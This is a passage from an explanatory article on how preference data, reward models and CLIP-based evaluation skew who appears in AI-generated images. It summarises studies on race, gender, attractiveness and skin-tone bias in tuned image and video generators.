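Luo and colleagues describe these improvements as limited. Because even lopsided sets of images score highly, a gain of a few points may represent a substantial change in who appears. Still, the fine-tuning method closed less than half the gap here, though it had nearly eliminated the gender skew in the four-occupation test. Age may be part of the reason, since the method hardly changed it in that earlier test.

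The study didn't include *LightFair*, embedding arithmetic, DiffLens, FairFlow or CO-ALIGN, so their performance on such a wide range of prompts is unknown. PreciseDebias, the best of the three methods it tested, uses a language model to rewrite the prompt and leaves both the encoder and the denoiser unchanged.

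## Preference tuning and reward models

After the main training, developers often tune a generator on a second dataset of people's choices between generated images. These choices can change who appears in the output even if the original training images were balanced.

### How choices become scores

*Pick-a-Pic* (2023) collected choices through a web app. A user writes a prompt and picks one of two images, and the app replaces the rejected image with a new one. A later version of the dataset has more than a million examples. For other datasets, annotators rank several images at once.

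A reward model is a network trained on these choices. As *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains, it learns to give the chosen image a higher score than the rejected one for the same prompt. In the usual version, the gap between the scores predicts the choice:

probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Suppose 60% of people shown two equally good portraits of nurses choose the one with the younger nurse. A reward model that learned this preference perfectly would score that portrait about 0.41 higher.

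Tuning can turn this mild preference into a strong one. Developers usually try to raise the reward while keeping the generator close to its original version. In an idealised form, tuning multiplies each image's probability by e^(score/β), then rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1. A smaller β allows a bigger departure from the original. If the generator showed younger and older nurses equally often before tuning and β is 0.2, about 88% of the nurses would be younger after tuning, although only 60% of people preferred them.

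Direct Preference Optimization, the method used for Stable Diffusion 3, skips the reward model and tunes the generator on the preference pairs, so the generator can learn the same preferences. Developers also use reward models to select the best of several images, filter training data and compare generators.

The result depends partly on who the annotators are. For *HPSv3* (2025), 56% of the annotators were women and 89% were aged 18 to 40. The paper presents their familiarity with current fashion as an advantage, but older people had little say in what counts as a good picture.

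### Scores for people who differ in race or gender

*Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested five widely used reward models. PickScore, ImageReward and HPS were trained on human preferences. CLIP and VQAScore measure how well an image matches its prompt. VQAScore does this by asking a vision-language model whether the image shows what the prompt describes.

The researchers used three collections of matched images. CausalFace contains faces, while SocialCounterfactuals and PAIRS show people in occupations and other settings. The people in each matched set differ mainly in race or gender, although details such as earrings, facial hair and the background sometimes vary too. Each reward model scored the images in a set against the same prompt, such as an occupation or "a photo of a dishonest person".

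HPS and ImageReward ranked White people highest and Asian people lowest on average, even for unflattering prompts, which suggests a general preference for White faces. VQAScore instead followed a stereotype, ranking White people highest for positive descriptions but much lower for negative ones. CLIP generally ranked Black people last. These average ranks show how consistently a model favours a group, but not how large the score differences are.

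The largest gender gaps were for occupations, which on average accounted for 27 of the 30 prompts with the biggest differences. Reward models tended to give higher scores to the gender that holds most of the jobs in an occupation in the United States. The exceptions were mainly occupations held mostly by women, in many of which men scored higher. The gaps were smaller in SocialCounterfactuals, where the reward model can use uniforms and workplaces as well as faces.

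### Optimising images for a high score

To see how these preferences affect images, Abdel Magid and colleagues used ReNO, a method that adjusts the starting noise to raise an image's reward while keeping the prompt and generator the same. For each of 15 occupations, they first searched for noise that produced a particular kind of person, such as an Asian woman, from a prompt that named only the occupation. They then optimised that noise for 100 steps and checked whether the person still looked the same.

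With HPS, 89.2% of the people in the images who were not White at the start looked White at the end, compared with 76.1% for ImageReward and 36.2% for CLIP. People who were White at the start nearly always stayed White. ImageReward also changed more than 39% of the women into men, and CLIP changed more than 26%.

The generators may have contributed to this. They probably show mostly White people by default, and the researchers had to search for noise that produced anyone else, so any disturbance might have pushed the picture back towards the default. But the direction of the reward also mattered, because when the researchers lowered it instead of raising it, people who were not White mostly stayed that way, and some others came to look Black.

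The racial labels are another weakness. They come from comparing each image's CLIP embedding with those of photographs of people who had stated their race. HPS is a fine-tuned version of CLIP, so optimising for HPS might shift an image's CLIP embedding more than it changes how the person looks. This is less likely to explain the result for ImageReward, which is built on a different network.

In a separate test, the prompts named the person's gender and asked for ordinary scenes, such as someone riding a bike. Optimising for PickScore raised the share of images that a classifier flagged as sexual by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. Some women who were clothed before optimisation appeared without clothes afterwards, although the prompts did not ask for this.

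All these experiments changed the noise in three fast generators, not the generators' weights. They show which way a reward shifts the output, but tuning the weights could have a smaller or larger effect.

### Attractive faces

In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) first tested whether people prefer attractive faces. They had 47 participants rank sets of four faces and told them that all the faces were AI-generated, although two in each set were photographs of celebrities. Participants then rated how attractive they found each face.

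Comparing only the two photographs removes the difference between real and generated images. Participants tended to give a higher rank to the photograph they found more attractive, both when asked to judge image quality (p = 0.0018) and, to a greater extent, when asked for their aesthetic preference (p = 0.0006). They rated attractiveness after ranking, so they may have rated a face as attractive partly because they had just ranked it highly.

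The researchers also simulated a leaderboard, on which generators gain or lose points as people choose between their images. When generated faces with an average attractiveness of 68 out of 100 competed against photographs averaging 34, the generated faces finished 124 points ahead, which corresponds to winning about two-thirds of the comparisons. When the photographs were more attractive, by 64 to 54, they led by only 12 points. The researchers set up these comparisons to test the effect, so the results show that attractiveness could distort a leaderboard but not how much it distorts real ones.

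To test whether reward models' scores reflect the same preference, Mannering and colleagues edited 100 celebrity faces, strengthening or weakening one of 40 attributes at a time. They then measured how closely each model's scores followed the strength of the edit.

| Scorer | Attribute with the strongest correlation | Correlation with "attractive" |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | Attractive | 0.68 |
| PickScore | Attractive | 0.64 |
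| HPSv3 | Attractive | 0.52 |
| MPS | Attractive | 0.49 |
| ImageReward | Narrow eyes (−0.39) | 0.30 |
| LAION-Aesthetics (control) | Blond hair (0.37) | Not in the top five |
| CLIP (control) | Heavy makeup (−0.33) | Not in the top five |

CLIP and the LAION-Aesthetics predictor served as controls because neither was trained on choices between images. CLIP is the more useful control because PickScore and HPSv2.1 both started as CLIP models. It gave lower scores to faces with makeup and lipstick and somewhat higher scores to male faces, but attractiveness was not among its five strongest correlations. PickScore and HPSv2.1 therefore probably acquired their preference for attractive faces from the preference data. The LAION-Aesthetics predictor is a weaker control because it was still trained on people's ratings of images.

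ImageReward showed the weakest effect of the five preference models. Its annotators judged how well an image matched the prompt, its fidelity and its harmlessness, while Pick-a-Pic users were instructed to choose the image they personally preferred. Different instructions might therefore produce a less biased reward model, as the user study also suggests. But ImageReward also has a different underlying network from PickScore and HPSv2.1, so the instructions may not be the only reason for its weaker effect.

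An edit that makes a face more attractive may also change other things about the picture. Mannering and colleagues therefore tested HPSv3 on two sets of unedited photographs. The correlation between attractiveness and score was 0.35 in both, so attractiveness accounted for about 12% of the variation in scores.

The most direct evidence that the preference affects the output comes from two generators they tuned, Stable Diffusion 1.5 with HPSv2.1 and a small generator of celebrity faces with PickScore. As tuning went on, the faces from both became younger, more often female and, according to a network trained on human ratings, more attractive. In the celebrity generator, tuning also commonly changed people who weren't White into White people.

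Optimising the noise can even override the prompt. For "a photo of an unattractive face", the generator PixArt-α produced faces with an average predicted attractiveness of 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. After 20 steps of optimisation for HPSv2.1, the average rose to 0.87. In a smaller test with 300 images, 61 of the people shown changed from male to female and three from female to male.

As a partial remedy, the researchers subtracted the part of the score that attractiveness predicts. For images from Stable Diffusion 3.5, this reduced the correlation between attractiveness and the HPSv3 score from 0.33 to 0.09. They did not tune a generator with the corrected scores.

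### From preference data to generated videos

*From Preferences to Prejudice* (Cai, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) tracked gender and ethnicity from preference data through reward models to tuned video generators. It found that the direction of the gender bias depends on the reward model. Optimising for ImageReward changed many of the women in generated videos to men, while optimising for HPSv2.1 changed men to women.

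Some image pairs in human preference datasets show a man in one image and a woman in the other doing the same thing. In such pairs from HPDv2, the dataset used to train HPSv2.0, people preferred the man for 18 of 26 activities. In Pick-a-Pic, people preferred the woman for 11 of 18 activities, a split that could easily be due to chance.

The researchers tested the reward models by having them score generated images of men and women in 42 activities, such as baking and reading, against prompts that didn't mention gender. They then tuned the same video generator with each reward model. They also trained two new reward models on millions of pairs that differed in gender, one with data in which the man always won and the other with data in which the woman did.

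The table gives each reward model's average score for men minus its average for women, in standard deviations. The last column is calculated from the paper's gender scores for prompts that named an ethnicity but no gender.

| Reward model used for tuning | Lean towards men | Men in the videos |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 90% |
| HPSv2.0 | +0.60 | 96% |
| HPSv2.1 | −0.10 | 61% |
| PickScore | −0.12 | 69% |
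| Trained to prefer men | +1.53 | 98% |
| Trained to prefer women | −0.74 | 65% |

The last two rows are a controlled experiment, because the two reward models differed only in which gender was preferred in the added pairs. They show that preference data can change who appears in the images. Real preferences are much less one-sided than these, but HPSv2.1 leaned only slightly towards women and still shifted the generator's output further than the model built to prefer them. In every case the output shifted in the direction the reward model leaned, but the size of the lean was a poor guide to the size of the shift.

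The results for ethnicity are weaker. White people were the most preferred group in both datasets, with 43% and 40% of the preferences, but they may have appeared in more of the images. The reward models' ethnic biases were small, and HPSv2.0 scored White people slightly below average. This conflicts with the strong preference for White people that Abdel Magid and colleagues found in HPS, perhaps because the two teams used different images and prompts.

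Cai and colleagues report that tuning with HPSv2.1 reduced the overrepresentation of White people in the videos. This reduction seems to be an artefact of the measure, which compares each group's share with an even split. The published figures add up only if the even split covers just the groups that appeared, and fewer groups appeared after tuning with HPSv2.1, which raises each group's even share. Converting the figures back into shares on that basis shows that White people made up 89% of the people before tuning and 93% after it. With the other two published reward models, the share was 87% or 88%.

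### Skin tone in real and generated faces

When two pictures show different people, a reward model may be responding to the lighting, the pose or the quality of the image. Xu (2026), in *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, avoided this by changing only the skin in a single picture. The audit covered the LAION-Aesthetics predictor, PickScore, ImageReward and HPSv2, and worked as follows:

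1. Take 210 photographs of real faces and 54 people generated with SDXL.
2. Make the skin lighter or darker by 5, 10 or 15 points on a 100-point lightness scale, leaving the rest of the picture alone.
3. Score each version against the neutral prompt "a photo" and compare it with the original.

The LAION-Aesthetics predictor gave higher scores to generated faces with darker skin. Choosing the highest-scoring of four images made the average skin tone about one level darker on dermatologists' six-level Fitzpatrick scale. With real faces, the predictor instead gave its highest scores to pictures close to the original and lower scores to both lighter and darker versions, with only a slight lean towards lighter skin.

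Xu then applied the same change in lightness to everything except the skin. The LAION-Aesthetics predictor and PickScore lowered their scores by about as much as before, so the penalty had little to do with skin. Xu calls this a fidelity preference, meaning that the scorer gives lower scores to pictures that differ from the original.

Only the LAION-Aesthetics predictor penalised all four kinds of edit, which included colour changes and blurring. PickScore gave higher scores to heavily blurred images, and HPSv2 penalised none of the edits. Small preferences also remained on real faces. Choosing the highest-scoring of four images shifted skin tone slightly darker with PickScore and slightly lighter with HPSv2.

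This audit weakens claims about skin tone that are based only on generated faces. As Xu acknowledges, it doesn't refute the racial gaps found by Abdel Magid and colleagues, because lightening someone's skin leaves their features and hair unchanged. However, the matched images in their study are also synthetic, so some of the gaps could come from how a generator draws each group.

That distinction may matter little for tuning. The reward model scores generated images, so if a generator draws Black people less convincingly, tuning could still push it towards showing fewer of them. The results on real faces matter more when developers use a scorer to filter training photographs.

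Xu's objection is weaker against the evidence on attractiveness. HPSv3, which Xu did not test, gave higher scores to attractive people in unedited photographs. A penalty for any edit would also lower the score whether the edit made a face more or less attractive, so it could not produce the strong correlations in one direction that Mannering and colleagues found. The objection also does not affect the controlled experiment by Cai and colleagues, which varied only the preferred gender.

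### When a skewed generator gets the better score

Researchers often measure how well a generator follows prompts by averaging the CLIP similarity between the prompt and the images. If CLIP gives images of men a higher similarity to "doctor" than images of women, a generator that shows only men will score higher than one that shows men and women equally.

*Bias Begets Bias* tested this with photographs of male and female doctors and nurses, collected by hand from Google Images. It scored every photograph against both "doctor" and "nurse". Men averaged 0.800 and women 0.780 for "doctor", while men averaged 0.772 and women 0.833 for "nurse". Better photographs of one gender can't explain these gaps, because the same pictures of men scored higher than those of women for "doctor" and lower for "nurse".

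Now suppose three generators produce pictures as good as these photographs and differ only in whom they show:

| Generator | "doctor" | "nurse" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only male doctors and only female nurses | 0.800 | 0.833 | 0.817 |
| Half men and half women for both | 0.790 | 0.803 | 0.796 |
| Only female doctors and only male nurses | 0.780 | 0.772 | 0.776 |

The fully stereotyped generator scores about 2.5% higher than the balanced one. The paper reports this advantage as more than 5%, but that figure matches the gap between the first and last rows.

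A developer who chose between generators by this score would pick the stereotyped one. The same bias can make a successful remedy look harmful. When FairPro made SANA's images more diverse, SANA's CLIP score on occupation prompts fell, but part of that drop may have occurred because CLIP gives higher scores to images of stereotypical people, not because the images followed the prompts less closely.

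The paper's best remedy is to compare each image with a separate phrase for each group and keep the highest result:

score = the larger of similarity(image, "male doctor") and similarity(image, "female doctor")

CLIP's closer association of "doctor" with men then no longer lowers the score of a picture of a female doctor. In the paper's test, this score stayed roughly constant as the share of men changed. The evaluator still has to decide which groups to list, and CLIP may be better at matching pictures of some groups to the phrases that describe them.
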